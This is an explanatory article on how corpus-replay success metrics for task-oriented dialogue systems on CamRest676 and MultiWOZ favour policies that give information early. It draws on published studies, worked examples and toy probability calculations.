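# Task-success scores on recorded dialogues: why they reward greedy systems and where human judges disagree

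## How is task success scored from recorded dialogues?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a user to complete a defined task, such as finding a restaurant or booking a train. Because the user has a goal, we can check at the end of the conversation whether the system found a suitable restaurant and whether the user got the phone number. The part of the system that decides what to say next is called its policy, as is the rule that part follows. One policy might ask about the price range before it names any restaurant, while another names a restaurant at once and gives the address and phone number without being asked.

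Developers can test a dialogue system by letting people talk to it and asking them afterwards whether they got what they wanted, or by writing a user simulator, a program that plays the user and reacts to the system's replies. A third method, corpus replay, takes a conversation that people have already had, keeps the user's turns unchanged, and replaces the recorded replies with the system's own. A script then checks the resulting text to decide whether the system completed the task. The recorded user cannot react to the new replies, so the score favours policies that give out information early. How this happens depends on what the script counts.

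### Goals, slots and the two corpora

Each recorded conversation began with a written goal. Mohapatra, Pandey and colleagues (2020), in *Simulated Chats for Building Dialog Systems*, reprint one in which the user needs a Saturday train from Ely to Cambridge that arrives by 11:45, wants to book it for eight people, and must get the reference number. The person playing the user mentioned only the day at first. They gave the stations and then the arrival time when the clerk asked for each, and the number of passengers once the clerk had found three trains and offered to book. The same user would probably have typed different sentences to a different clerk.

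The attributes in a goal are called slots. The user can narrow the search with informable slots, such as area or price range. Once the system has found something, the user can ask for the values of requestable slots, such as phone number or address. A slot can be both informable and requestable.

The evidence on corpus scores comes mainly from two collections of dialogues, both recorded in Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a person (the "wizard") plays the system. Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016) describe the smaller one in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. A worker playing the user saw a task, such as finding a Chinese restaurant in the north of Cambridge. A worker playing the wizard entered the user's latest wishes in a form, looked at a table of matching restaurants and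 typed an answer. Each worker read the dialogue so far and wrote a single turn, so nobody had to wait for a partner. The collection took about three days and cost roughly 400 US dollars.

The resulting dataset, CamRest676, contains 676 dialogues, some of them unfinished, with about 2,750 turns in total, according to *Latent Intention Dialogue Models* (Wen, Miao and colleagues, 2017). Its database lists 99 restaurants. Users can search by food, price range and area, and can ask for any of these or for the address, phone number or postcode. Researchers usually set aside a fifth of the dialogues, about 135, for testing, so each dialogue changes the success rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

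*MultiWOZ* is more than ten times as large, with 10,438 dialogues in seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and the police. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected them by having 1,249 workers play tourists and clerks at a city information centre. About two thirds of the dialogues, 7,032, involve more than one domain. Some goals are impossible to meet at first. For example, one tells the user to look for a moderately priced Australasian restaurant near the hotel, and to settle for British food if there isn't one. Budzianowski and colleagues included only fully successful dialogues in the test set of 1,000.

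### The definition of success

The definition is older than its use on recordings. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) give it in a footnote to *Learning from Real Users*: the system succeeds if it provides all the information the user requests about an entity that satisfies the user's constraints, such as the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north. They meant it for live conversations with simulated or paid users. Even there, in their experience, paid users strayed from the goal at least 20% of the time, and the success check then reported a failure even if the system had supplied everything the user asked for. They therefore also asked users whether the dialogue had succeeded, and trained only on dialogues where the user's answer and the check agreed.

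In their 2016 paper, Wen and colleagues applied the definition to recordings and split it into two measures. The match rate is the share of dialogues in which the restaurant selected at the end fits the goal. The success rate is the share in which the system also answered all the user's requests for information. A version of their system without a component for detecting requests had a match rate of 89.7% but a success rate of 30.6%.

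A goal with several domains needs a stricter rule, because the conversation may move from the hotel to the train and back, and the last thing on offer settles only one of them. As Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, set out the MultiWOZ version, a dialogue must pass two tests in every domain of its goal: the last entity that the system offered satisfies the constraints, and the system mentioned every requestable slot on the goal's list. In symbols, for a domain d let O be the set of database entries last offered, G the set of entries that satisfy the goal, M the slots mentioned and R the slots required. Then

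- the dialogue counts towards the Inform rate if O is non-empty and O ⊆ G for every d;
- it counts towards the corpus success rate if, in addition, R ⊆ M for every d.

Each rate is the share of test dialogues that pass. A dialogue fails if any of its domains fails, so a system that handled each domain correctly 85% of the time, independently, would pass about 72% of two-domain goals. Budzianowski and colleagues trained the same type of model on the restaurant corpus and on MultiWOZ, and supplied it with the wizards' record of what the user wanted. Its Inform rate was above 99% on the restaurant corpus and about 71% on MultiWOZ. The best success rates were 75% and 61%, respectively.

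The criterion for success changed when scoring moved from live users to recordings. Su and colleagues referred to information *asked of* the system. The MultiWOZ test compares the slots mentioned anywhere in the dialogue with a list fixed in advance, regardless of the order of question and answer.

### The procedure, step by step

The scoring script works on delexicalised text, in which placeholders replace concrete values, so a hotel's phone number becomes [hotel_phone]. Developers delexicalise the dialogues before training, and the trained system then outputs placeholders too. Wen and colleagues did this so that a model could learn one pattern for all restaurants from little data.

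1. The system receives the conversation up to the user's latest recorded turn and writes a delexicalised reply.
2. The script searches the reply for placeholders of requestable slots and adds them to a running list for the domain in question.
3. If the reply contains a placeholder that names an entity (a venue name or a train number), the script queries the database with the current dialogue state, which is the record of the constraints collected so far. The result replaces any earlier offer in that domain. Without a name, the offer stays as it was.
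4. After the last turn, the script compares the last offer with the entries that satisfy the goal, and the running list with the slots that the goal requires.

Scoring scripts differ in details such as whether they draw one entry at random from the query result or compare the whole set.

The scored responses contain placeholders instead of actual restaurant names and phone numbers. When the system produces a name placeholder, the scorer uses the dialogue state at that moment to determine what was offered. A phone placeholder earns credit without anyone looking up a number. A misspelt venue name therefore cannot lower the score, but the output is unfit for a real user until someone fills in the values. Of the twelve systems whose code Nekvinda and Dušek could inspect, only four came with a script for doing so.

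### One dialogue scored by hand

Nekvinda and Dušek print a short MultiWOZ dialogue with the replies of UBAR, a system built on the language model GPT-2. The user's goal is to find a cheap Chinese restaurant and get its address and postcode. Four entries in the database match: 19185, 19197, 19212 and 19219.

The user asks for cheap Chinese food. In the recording, the clerk suggested a restaurant, Charlie Chan, and offered to book it. UBAR instead says how many restaurants there are and asks which area the user prefers. The user's next recorded turn doesn't answer UBAR's question but says yes, book it, and send the address. UBAR says it has made a booking and gives a name and an address. The user then says there is no need to book and asks for the postcode and area, which UBAR gives before they exchange goodbyes.

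| Turn | Placeholders that matter | Dialogue state | Offer on record | Required slots mentioned so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Chinese, cheap | none | none |
| 2 | name, address | Chinese, cheap, centre | 19185, 19212, 19219 | address |
| 3 | name, postcode | Chinese, cheap, centre | 19185, 19212, 19219 | address, postcode |
| 4 | none | Chinese, cheap, centre | 19185, 19212, 19219 | address, postcode |

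All three entries offered are among the four that satisfy the goal, so the dialogue counts towards the Inform rate. The address and the postcode are both on the list, so it also counts as a success. If UBAR had left out the postcode, the dialogue would still have counted towards the Inform rate, but not as a success. If UBAR had never produced a name, the dialogue would have counted towards neither.

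Several things in the conversation have no effect on the result. The user accepts an offer that UBAR never made. UBAR reports that it has booked a table without having the day, the time or the number of guests. The user asks for the area in the third turn, but the goal does not list it, so the result would have been the same if UBAR had not answered.

The dialogue state also contains the word "centre", which neither the user nor UBAR had mentioned by that point. It comes from the recorded clerk, who had said that Charlie Chan is in the centre. It doesn't change the result here, because a search without it would have returned the four qualifying entries and the dialogue would still have passed.

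### What the system reads and what the script reads

The stray "centre" shows that replay involves two texts, the history the system receives before it replies and the text the script scores afterwards.

In the set-up Nekvinda and Dušek describe, the history contains the recorded clerk's replies. At the third turn, UBAR's input is a conversation in which the clerk has already recommended Charlie Chan and given the address, regardless of what UBAR wrote at those turns. A developer could instead feed the system its own earlier replies.

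The script, however, always scores the system's own replies, interleaved with the recorded user turns. Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this combination a pseudo-dialogue, and they call it a context mismatch when a recorded user turn does not fit the reply before it. They write that in the usual success rate all earlier system turns come from the tested policy, whereas Nekvinda and Dušek write that the system generates its replies from the recorded context. Both statements are true, because the first describes the text that the script scores and the second describes the text that the system receives.

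With the recorded history, a bad reply in one turn cannot confuse the system in the next, because the clerk's good reply replaces it. The system's input also never contains a context mismatch. Mismatches arise only in the pseudo-dialogue, and the script does not check for them. Lubis and colleagues give an example of a dialogue that receives full marks even though the system announces a hotel booking, with its reference number, one turn before the user says that the suggestion sounds perfect and asks for a reservation and the number.

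But the recorded history can also lower a system's score unfairly. In the UBAR example, the recorded clerk named the restaurant in the first turn, then gave only the address, and then only the postcode. Suppose a system asks about the area in the first turn, as UBAR did, and then copies the clerk word for word. Its later replies fit the recorded history, which already contains the restaurant's name. But the name never appears in the pseudo-dialogue, so there is no offer and the dialogue fails. Nekvinda and Dušek remark that the system must in practice name the venue at the single suitable turn.

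If the system gets its own replies as history, it can detect that it has not named a restaurant yet. But its input then contains the mismatch, and it has to interpret a user who says "book it" when no restaurant has come up.

When the clerks' own replies are scored, there is no mismatch because the two texts are the same. The clerks still score below 100%. On the MultiWOZ test set, Nekvinda and Dušek measured an Inform rate of 93.7% and a success rate of 90.9% for them, while Lubis and colleagues, using the original script, got 90.4% and 82.3%. Budzianowski and colleagues had selected these dialogues as fully successful, so the missing points must come from faulty labels, faulty placeholders or the script itself. These faults are worth keeping in mind when two systems differ by only a few points. On CamRest676, the human replies score 91.6% in the 2017 paper by Wen, Miao and colleagues, though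 unfinished dialogues may explain part of the gap there.

### BLEU, and why replay became the default

Papers usually report BLEU alongside Inform and success, as a proxy for fluency. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with a human reference text. In dialogue, the only reference is the recorded reply, although many other replies might have worked just as well.

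Mohapatra and colleagues, among others, report a single Combined score, which is BLEU + 0.5 × (Inform + Success), with all three metrics on a scale from 0 to 100.

Budzianowski and colleagues said they reported three metrics at once because testing without real users can mislead. The advantage of replay was convenience. Trials with paid users take time and money; Lubis and colleagues collected 400 conversations per system for their own comparison. Building a user simulator takes a lot of manual work, and the results are only as good as the simulator. A replay script needs no users, so developers can run it as often as they like to compare dozens of versions of a model. Other groups can repeat the test with the same script and recordings. Lubis and colleagues criticize the corpus scores but still describe them as practical, reproducible and scalable, and as the field's default benchmark at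 the time.

Evaluating MultiWOZ systems with automatic scores alone was common by 2021. Of the papers behind the 13 systems that Nekvinda and Dušek examined, seven reported only BLEU, Inform and success, four added human ratings of single replies, and two had people judge whole dialogues.

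## Why does a fixed user favour systems that give information early?

A system with a greedy policy names a restaurant and adds its address, phone number and postcode before the user asks for them, while a system with a patient policy gives each detail only when asked. Many people would be content with either, but the greedy policy scores higher in corpus replay. Wen and colleagues attributed this in 2017 to the fixed turns of the recorded user. The way the scoring script counts mentions also contributes, and would remain a problem even if the user could react.

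Below, "greedy" always refers to giving information early, but the word has other meanings in the same literature. Greedy decoding is a way of producing text in which a model picks the most probable next word at each step. *UBAR* (Yang, Li and Quan, 2020) uses greedy decoding, yet in one of the paper's examples its system asks a question where a system that gives information early would name a hotel. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a greedy choice is the action with the highest estimated value, and Lubis and colleagues use the word in that sense.

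### Extra mentions cost nothing

Take a goal with one domain, and let m₁, m₂, …, m_T be the sets of requestable slots whose placeholders appear in the system's replies at turns 1 to T. The script's list at the end of the dialogue is

M = m₁ ∪ m₂ ∪ … ∪ m_T,

and the dialogue passes this part of the test if M contains the required slots R. Adding a slot to any reply either enlarges M or leaves it as it was. An extra mention can therefore turn a failure into a pass, but never a pass into a failure. A system that puts every requestable placeholder into one reply has passed this part for the domain, whatever it writes in the other turns.

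The test requires full recall but does not measure precision. Recall is the share of the required slots that the system mentioned, and precision is the share of the mentioned slots that the user needed. The dialogue-system paper *BORT* (2022) makes the same distinction, describing the success rate as a measure of recall.

Irrelevant replies don't lower the score either. In Lubis and colleagues' dialogue with the premature hotel booking, the user looks for a place to stay, then asks about its star rating, then asks for something in a particular price range. The system answers all three turns with a hotel's name, phone number and postcode. It never says how many stars the hotel has, but the dialogue still receives full marks.

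BLEU tends to fall when a reply contains phrases that the recorded clerk did not use, so the Combined score penalises excess, but only slightly. A system that gains ten points on both Inform and success can lose ten points of BLEU and break even, and the BLEU scores of the 13 systems that Nekvinda and Dušek compared ranged only from about 10 to 23.

Placeholders remove another risk of giving information early. In a live conversation, a system that volunteers a phone number has to choose a restaurant first, and if it chooses badly, the number is useless. In replay, the phone placeholder earns credit even if the user has not yet given the price range. The script also keeps the list of mentioned slots when the offer changes, so a system can give one restaurant's phone number, switch to another restaurant when the user adds a constraint, and pass without giving the second number. Su and colleagues'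 original definition would not have allowed this, because it tied the information to a suitable entity.

The rule scores early and late mentions the same. A system that gave no useful information until the user's goodbye and then listed everything would still pass. Giving information early is safer, though, because the system isn't told how many turns are left or when the user will move on from the restaurant to the train. Giving the address at the first opportunity and repeating it later also provides several chances to produce the placeholder.

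### Naming a venue at every turn

The other half of the test checks the last offer, which depends on the dialogue state when the system last produced a name. Suppose the database has ten Chinese restaurants, four of them cheap, and the user mentions price only in the second turn. If a system names a restaurant only in the first turn, its recorded offer is all ten. It fails if the script requires every restaurant in the offer to fit the goal, and passes four times out of ten if the script picks one at random. A system that produces a name in both turns passes under either version, because its recorded offer contains only the four cheap restaurants.

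A system that names a venue at every turn doesn't have to judge when the user has finished giving constraints, because its final query will use all of them.

Naming a venue repeatedly is not quite as safe as repeating a phone number, because if the system misreads the user late in the conversation, the new query replaces a good offer with a bad one or an empty result. Some scoring scripts reduce this risk by looking up the venue's name once the dialogue state contains it and ignoring the other constraints. Nekvinda and Dušek point out that the recorded history often supplies the right name, so the lookup can succeed even when the system has misunderstood the user.

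### What a patient system loses

A patient system, unlike a greedy one, depends on the user's next turn. When it asks which part of town the user prefers, the question helps only once the user answers. *Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation* (2020) describes corpus-based evaluation as turning an interactive task into a set of one-step response tasks. In a one-step task, the question doesn't help because the user never answers it.

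In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) illustrate the resulting context mismatch, which they call policy mismatch. In one example, a user wants Indian food. The recorded clerk says there are five such restaurants and asks about the price range, and the user answers that expensive would be great. A system under test also reports five restaurants but asks about the area, which is an equally sensible question. The recorded user still replies that expensive would be great. In another example, the system asks where a taxi should pick the user up, and the user replies with an arrival time. The system then asks about the destination, although it still has no pickup location.

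A mismatch like this does not lower the score if the information comes up again later. It does lower the score if the system misses a turn in which it should have named the venue or given the address, and the recording has no other suitable turn.

Systems that wait for questions also score worse when the recorded clerk volunteered information. In a MultiWOZ dialogue that Nekvinda and Dušek reprint, the user asks for information on Queens' College. The clerk gives the location, postcode, phone number and entrance fee in one reply, and the user says thank you and goodbye. If the system under test had asked what the user wanted to know, the recorded user would still have said goodbye. The recorded user never had to ask for the phone number, so a system that waits for that question never gives it.

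Real systems reply in this way. Nekvinda and Dušek list the replies of all 13 systems to a user who wants to know more about the university's botanic gardens. Two of them, HDSA and UniConv, give a few facts and ask whether the user would like the address. The recorded clerk had already given the address at that point, so the user in the recording had no reason to accept this offer. LAVA, a system from Lubis and colleagues, gives the name, address, postcode and phone number at once. It produces almost the same sentence for a user in a different dialogue looking for an expensive restaurant in the centre.

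This invented example combines these losses. The user's goal is to find a cheap Italian restaurant and get its address and phone number. In the recording, the user asks for cheap Italian food, and the clerk names a restaurant and gives its address. The user says that sounds good and asks for the phone number. The clerk gives it, and the user says goodbye.

A patient system replies to the first turn by asking which part of town the user prefers. A live user would say that any part will do, hear a suggestion, and then ask for the address and phone number. The recorded user says that it sounds good and asks for the phone number, although the system hasn't named a restaurant. If the history given to the system contains its own earlier reply, it can work out that no restaurant has come up, choose one, and give the name and number. If the history contains the recorded clerk's reply instead, it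 already includes a name and address, so the system gives only the number. A greedy system gives a name, address, phone number and postcode in its first reply, so it passes before the user's second turn.

| System and history | Placeholders after turn 1 | Placeholders after turn 2 | Inform | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, own replies as history | none | name, phone | yes | no, address missing |
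| Patient, clerk's replies as history | none | phone | no | no |
| Greedy, either history | name, address, phone, postcode | the same | yes | yes |

Yang and colleagues found a real example of the same pattern. The user wants a four-star hotel with free parking. Their system, UBAR, asks about price range or area instead of naming a hotel, and the recorded user then asks to book the hotel. UBAR names a hotel in its next reply if the history contains its own question, but not if it contains the clerk's reply instead.

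Yang and colleagues also measured how much this matters over the whole MultiWOZ test set. With the clerks' replies and the other recorded annotations as history, UBAR's Inform rate was 88.4% and its success rate 76.6%. When the history contained only UBAR's own output, the rates were 95.4% and 80.7%. Keeping the recorded dialogue states and replacing only the clerks' actions and replies with UBAR's own raised success to 82.3%, so the recorded states did not cause the lower figures. A simpler version of the system, trained on single turns, improved from 73.1% to 79.5% when its history contained its own replies.

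These scores are probably too high, because Nekvinda and Dušek found that the original UBAR evaluation had used some of the recorded annotations. They measured a success rate of only 70.3%. The differences between the scores are still informative because they come from the same system under two kinds of history. They show that a system can recover some of the missed turns if it has an accurate record of what it said. Yang and colleagues call this set-up more realistic, which is true of the system's side of the conversation but not the user's.

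### A toy calculation

The size of the effect depends on how many chances the system gets. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a goal requires three slots, the offer is always right, and the system manages to produce a slot's placeholder 80% of the times it should. Assume also that these attempts are independent of each other. With n required slots, k chances for each and a probability p of getting it right each time, the chance of covering all of them is

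(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n.

In replay, a patient system gets one chance to give each slot, at the turn where the recorded user asks for it. A greedy system that tries to give all three slots in each of three replies gets three chances per slot. With a live user who repeats an unanswered question up to twice, a patient system also gets three chances per slot.

| System and user | Chances per slot | Probability of success |
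|---|---|---|
| Patient system, recorded user | 1 | 0.8³ = 0.51 |
| Greedy system, recorded user | 3 | (1 − 0.2³)³ = 0.98 |
| Patient system, live user who asks again | 3 | (1 − 0.2³)³ = 0.98 |

The systems in all three rows are equally good at producing a slot when they try. In replay, the patient system scores 46 points below the greedy one, but the difference disappears once the user can repeat a question. To reach 0.98 with one chance per slot, the patient system would have to be right 99.2% of the time instead of 80%.

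This takes the live user a little extra effort, an average of 3.72 questions instead of three. The greedy system's user has to read about seven pieces of information (nine attempts at 80%) to get the three they need. The success rate doesn't count the extra questions or the extra reading.

The gap between the two systems grows with the number of required slots. With six slots, which a two-domain goal might have, the patient system's chance of passing in replay falls to 26%, while the greedy system's is still 95%. The gap shrinks when the systems are more reliable. With three slots and p = 0.95, the patient system passes 86% of the time and the greedy one almost always.

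The assumption of independence favours the greedy system. A system that has never learned to produce the postcode placeholder in the hotel domain will fail on every attempt. If every miss were of this kind, extra attempts would not help and all three rows would be 0.51. Actual systems will fall somewhere between these two cases. They do get several turns in which to try, since the MultiWOZ test set has 7,372 system replies in 1,000 dialogues, or about seven per dialogue, and CamRest676 has about four, although some of those replies belong to another domain or only say goodbye.

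### Two causes that need different repairs

The toy calculation isolates the effect of the fixed user. The script has a separate fault, which is that it doesn't penalise systems for giving unnecessary slots. The Italian restaurant example can show how the two interact. Suppose the script reported an F1 score as well as success. F1 combines precision P and recall R' as 2PR'/(P + R'), so it falls when a system gives slots that the goal did not require. The goal requires the address and the phone number. In replay with its own history, the patient system mentions only the phone number, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. The greedy system gives the address, phone number and postcode, so its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1.

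| User | Success, patient | Success, greedy | F1, patient | F1, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | fail | pass | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Live | pass | pass | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If the score takes precision into account but the user is still recorded, the greedy system stays ahead, because the recorded user never asks for the address. Letting the user react while keeping the original score produces a tie, because that score doesn't penalise the unneeded postcode. The patient system comes out ahead only with both changes. It may not deserve to, since some users would be glad to have the postcode.

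The literature has examples of each partial repair. *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020) trains a system together with a simulated user, so the user reacts. A dialogue counts as successful if the booked entities match the constraints and inform recall is 1, meaning the system gave everything the user requested. Precision is not part of this definition, though the paper reports an F1 score and the number of turns separately.

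Cheng and colleagues also let their system converse with a simulated user that reacts, and trained both by rewarding successful dialogues. In one of the resulting conversations, the user asks for a restaurant's postcode and phone number, and the system replies "Cote is cb21uf", giving the restaurant's name and postcode. This reply isn't greedy, because the user had asked for the postcode, but it shows that a reactive user doesn't fix a score based only on the presence of certain items. Cheng and colleagues attribute the odd phrasing to the importance of names and postcodes for the Inform and success rates.

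The opposite fix is to keep the recorded user and change the score. Papers on CamRest676 often report Success F1, which counts unrequested slots as errors. *Effective Data Augmentation Approaches to End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019) reports the counts for a system trained with and without additional, more varied dialogues. Without the extra dialogues, the system correctly supplied 422 requested slots, missed 115 and gave 55 unrequested ones. With them, it supplied 467, missed 67 and gave 62 unrequested ones. Success F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.879, almost entirely because recall improved. The ordinary success rate would have ignored the unrequested slots in both versions. However, Success F1 does not measure how many of the missed slots the system would have supplied if the user had been able to ask again.

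### When the bias is weak

A patient system is at less of a disadvantage when the recorded user makes several requests in one turn. If the user asks for the address, phone number and postcode together, the system can give all three in one reply, regardless of which the recorded clerk might have volunteered. In a live conversation printed by Wen and colleagues in 2017, for example, a person asks for the address and phone number together and the system supplies both. If a recorded user did the same, the system would have fewer separate turns to miss. Suppose, in the toy calculation, that the system either answers such a combined request in full or misses it altogether. A patient system then passes 80% of the time instead of 51%, while a greedy one with three such chances passes 99% of the time. The gap shrinks from 46 points to 19, but it doesn't close because the recorded user still asks only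 once.

The advantage of giving information early also depends on how the recorded clerks behaved. Where clerks waited for questions, the users' turns contain those questions, which a system that also waits can answer, but the questions are missing where clerks volunteered the details. If a goal requires no requestable slots, extra mentions of them bring no advantage, though naming a venue repeatedly still helps.

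A system that closely imitates the clerks will also run into fewer mismatches, since it tends to ask the questions that the recorded user goes on to answer. It is hard to say how often current systems depart from the recording. Cheng and colleagues report that one system, MTTOD, had an average BLEU score of 19.47 on MultiWOZ, but that 4,686 of its 7,372 replies, nearly two thirds, scored below 1. They take this as a sign of mismatch, though the evidence is weak because a reply can do the same thing as the clerk's in different words and still score close to zero. Replayed dialogues also scored lower than the original recordings on their separate measure of coherence, which is more direct evidence of mismatch.

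The bias matters most when the systems being compared differ in how much information they give without being asked. Two patient systems that ask similar questions will lose points in similar places, so their ranking may well be right even though both scores are too low. When a patient system is compared with a greedy one, the patient system loses more points to the bias, so the ranking may be wrong too.

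## What did the 2017 study that described this flaw find?

In 2017, Wen and colleagues introduced a new system, the Latent Intention Dialogue Model (LIDM), and found that its scores on recorded dialogues disagreed with the reports of live users. To explain the disagreement, they wrote in a sentence and a footnote that the corpus success rate favours greedy policies.

### A system that chooses an intention before it writes

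LIDM builds on the neural dialogue model (NDM) that Wen and colleagues published in 2016. Both systems condense the conversation into a state with three parts: an encoding of the user's latest sentence, the estimated probabilities of what the user wants in each slot, and the number of matching restaurants in the database. NDM generates a reply directly from this state, while LIDM first chooses one of a fixed number of "intentions" to guide the wording.

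Write s for the state, z for the intention and m for the reply. A small policy network assigns each intention a probability π(z | s), and another network writes the reply word by word from s and z. The probability of a reply is therefore

p(m | s) = Σ_z p(m | z, s) π(z | s).

The intentions are latent, meaning the recordings don't label them and the model has to infer them. To make this easier, Wen and colleagues grouped the recorded replies by their content words and assigned the largest groups to numbered intentions. One group had 138 replies containing "thank" and "goodbye", and another had 42 replies that gave a phone number and an address. These automatic labels covered 35% to 43% of the replies. Wen and colleagues trained versions of the model with 50, 70 and 100 intentions.

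One intention might lead the system to ask about the area, and another to name a restaurant and give its phone number. The policy network therefore largely determines whether the system is patient or greedy, and developers can retrain it without changing the part that writes the sentences.

### Tuning the policy on recordings

Wen and colleagues did this in a second stage of training, using reinforcement learning. They went through the training dialogues three times. At each turn, the system wrote a reply m in place of the clerk's recorded reply m̂ and received the reward

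r = 0.5 × sBLEU(m, m̂) + c,

where c is 1 if the new reply improves the success of the dialogue relative to the recorded one, −1 if it degrades it, and 0 otherwise. The sBLEU term is the BLEU score of the single reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a perfect copy of the clerk's sentence earns only half a point, while a reply that turns a success into a failure costs a whole one.

On the test set, the clerks' own replies succeed in 91.6% of dialogues. If the training dialogues are similar, the system seldom has a failed dialogue to fix, so c mainly penalizes leaving out something the clerk supplied. A policy can avoid most of these penalties by giving the address and phone number whenever it names a restaurant.

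This training involves no real or simulated users. In his doctoral thesis, *Recurrent Neural Network Language Generation for Dialogue Systems*, Wen (2018) explains that training such a system directly with real users was difficult. He considered a simulated user impossible because it would have had to converse in full sentences.

### The scores on recordings

The 2017 paper compares LIDM with three versions of NDM. The first is the plain system, the second adds an attention mechanism that lets the network focus on different slots as it generates a response, and the third adds automatically generated labels to that.

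| System | Corpus success rate | BLEU (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| NDM | 76.1% | 0.212 |
| NDM, attention | 79.0% | 0.224 |
| NDM, attention and automatic labels | 81.8% | 0.240 |
| LIDM, 50 intentions | 66.9% | 0.238 |
| LIDM, 70 intentions | 61.0% | 0.246 |
| LIDM, 100 intentions | 63.2% | 0.242 |
| LIDM, 50 intentions, tuned | 82.4% | 0.231 |
| LIDM, 70 intentions, tuned | 81.6% | 0.230 |
| LIDM, 100 intentions, tuned | 84.6% | 0.240 |
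| Human replies | 91.6% | 1.000 |

Before tuning, all three versions of LIDM score below the plain NDM. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the first stage of training fits the recorded replies and does not optimize for task success. Tuning raises the success rate by 15.5 to 21.4 points and hardly changes BLEU.

The LIDM percentages are consistent with a test set of 136 dialogues. With 100 intentions, the system succeeded on 86 dialogues before tuning and 115 afterwards. The margin of error on such a difference is about 10 points, so the 21.4-point improvement is unlikely to be due to the choice of test dialogues.

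### The trial with live users

Wen and colleagues then recruited paid judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each judge received a task, held a typed conversation with one of the systems and rated it afterwards. The judges held 200 conversations each with NDM, untuned LIDM and tuned LIDM. They scored comprehension, meaning how well the system seemed to understand the user, and naturalness from 1 to 5.

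| System | Human-rated success | Turns per conversation | Comprehension | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 91.5% | 4.45 | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| LIDM | 92.0% | 4.54 | 4.40 | 4.29 |
| LIDM, tuned | 93.0% | 4.29 | 4.40 | 4.28 |

The success rates correspond to 183, 184 and 186 conversations out of 200. Wen and colleagues found both versions of LIDM significantly more natural than NDM. They mark the gain in comprehension over NDM as significant only for the untuned version, although both versions have the same average to two decimal places. They mark no difference in success or number of turns as significant.

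Untuned LIDM trailed NDM by at least nine points on the recorded dialogues, yet live users rated the two almost equally successful. The paper attributes this discrepancy mainly to "a flaw in the corpus-based success metric", which favours greedy policies because the user's behaviour is fixed. According to the footnote, the system gives as much information as possible in the early turns, in case the user's later turns do not fit the planned conversation.

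### The example conversations

The paper prints one example conversation with untuned LIDM and two with the tuned version. In the untuned conversation, the user asks for Indonesian food, hears that there is none, and asks about Indian food instead. After the user chooses the east side of town, the system suggests Curry Prince. The user asks for the address and phone number, the system gives both, and they say goodbye after five exchanges.

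One of the two conversations with tuned LIDM begins with the same two requests. This time the system answers the question about Indian food with the address and phone number of a restaurant called The Gandhi, and the user says thank you and goodbye. In the other, the user wants cheap Chinese food in the centre. The system gives the address and phone number of Golden House in its first reply, and the user says "that is all".

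The greedy replies seem convenient for these two users. The conversation about The Gandhi also shows a possible drawback, since the system never asked which part of town the user preferred. The paper doesn't include the user's task for this conversation, so a reader cannot tell whether a restaurant in the centre was suitable.

The conversations are illustrations, not a random sample. Wen's thesis includes a conversation with NDM in which the user's lines match, almost word for word, those of the user who ends up with Curry Prince. Someone may have reused the lines to make the systems easier to compare.

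Wen and colleagues also cite the turn counts as evidence of greedy behaviour, describing the tuned system's conversations as much shorter. The difference from untuned LIDM is a quarter of a turn, or one exchange saved in every four conversations. A system that volunteers information would be expected to have shorter conversations, but this difference is modest. The paper does not report how often each system gave an address or phone number before the user asked, which would have been more direct evidence.

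### Can the trial support the explanation?

With 100 intentions, tuning raised LIDM's success rate on the corpus by 21.4 points but its human-rated success by only one point. The human rating could have risen by at most eight points, because live users had already rated the untuned model successful in 92% of conversations.

The trial was also too small to measure a difference of one point. At a success rate of 92%, 200 conversations give a 95% margin of error of about 4 points for each system. The 95% interval for the difference between tuned and untuned LIDM runs from roughly −4 to +6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 92% and 93% would require about 11,000 conversations per system.

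High ratings were normal for this kind of trial. In his thesis, Wen reports an earlier trial in which judges rated NDM successful in 98% of 245 conversations. In another, with 164 comparisons, judges rated NDM successful 96.95% of the time and a hand-written, rule-based system 95.12%. These ratings barely reflected the difference the judges saw between the two systems. When Wen asked which one they preferred, 50% chose NDM, 24% chose the rule-based system, and the rest were undecided.

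The gap between recorded and live success rates is more informative than the one-point gain. With 100 intentions, untuned LIDM passed 63.2% of recorded dialogues, while its live users reported success 92% of the time, a difference of almost 29 points that sampling error cannot explain. The fixed user is a plausible cause, since missed turns alone produced an even larger gap in the toy calculation above.

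But the two rates also measure different things. The script checks every requirement of a written goal, while the judges reported whether they thought they had succeeded. A judge who forgets that the task included a postcode may report success after a conversation that the script would count as a failure. Su and colleagues had found that paid users often strayed from their goals, so such mistakes are plausible. They would raise the live rates of all three systems, greedy or not.

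The systems also chose their replies differently in the two tests. On the recordings, LIDM always used its most probable intention and then searched for the best wording. With live users, it drew at random from its five most probable intentions. In one printed conversation, untuned LIDM suggests Curry Prince. Its most probable intention, at 62%, leads it to offer the phone number, while another, at 19%, leads it to give the number immediately. In another, tuned LIDM suggests The Gandhi. Its most probable intention, at 51%, leads it to give the address and phone number, while the next two, at 21% and 12%, lead it only to describe the restaurant. Random choice therefore sometimes makes the untuned system greedier and the tuned system less greedy, so the policies the judges met may have differed less than those scored on recordings.

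The paper also leaves some doubt about which systems the judges used. It does not state how many intentions LIDM had in the live trial, although the sample conversations come from the version with 100. It calls the baseline just NDM, while Wen's thesis gives the same live results and calls the baseline the version with attention.

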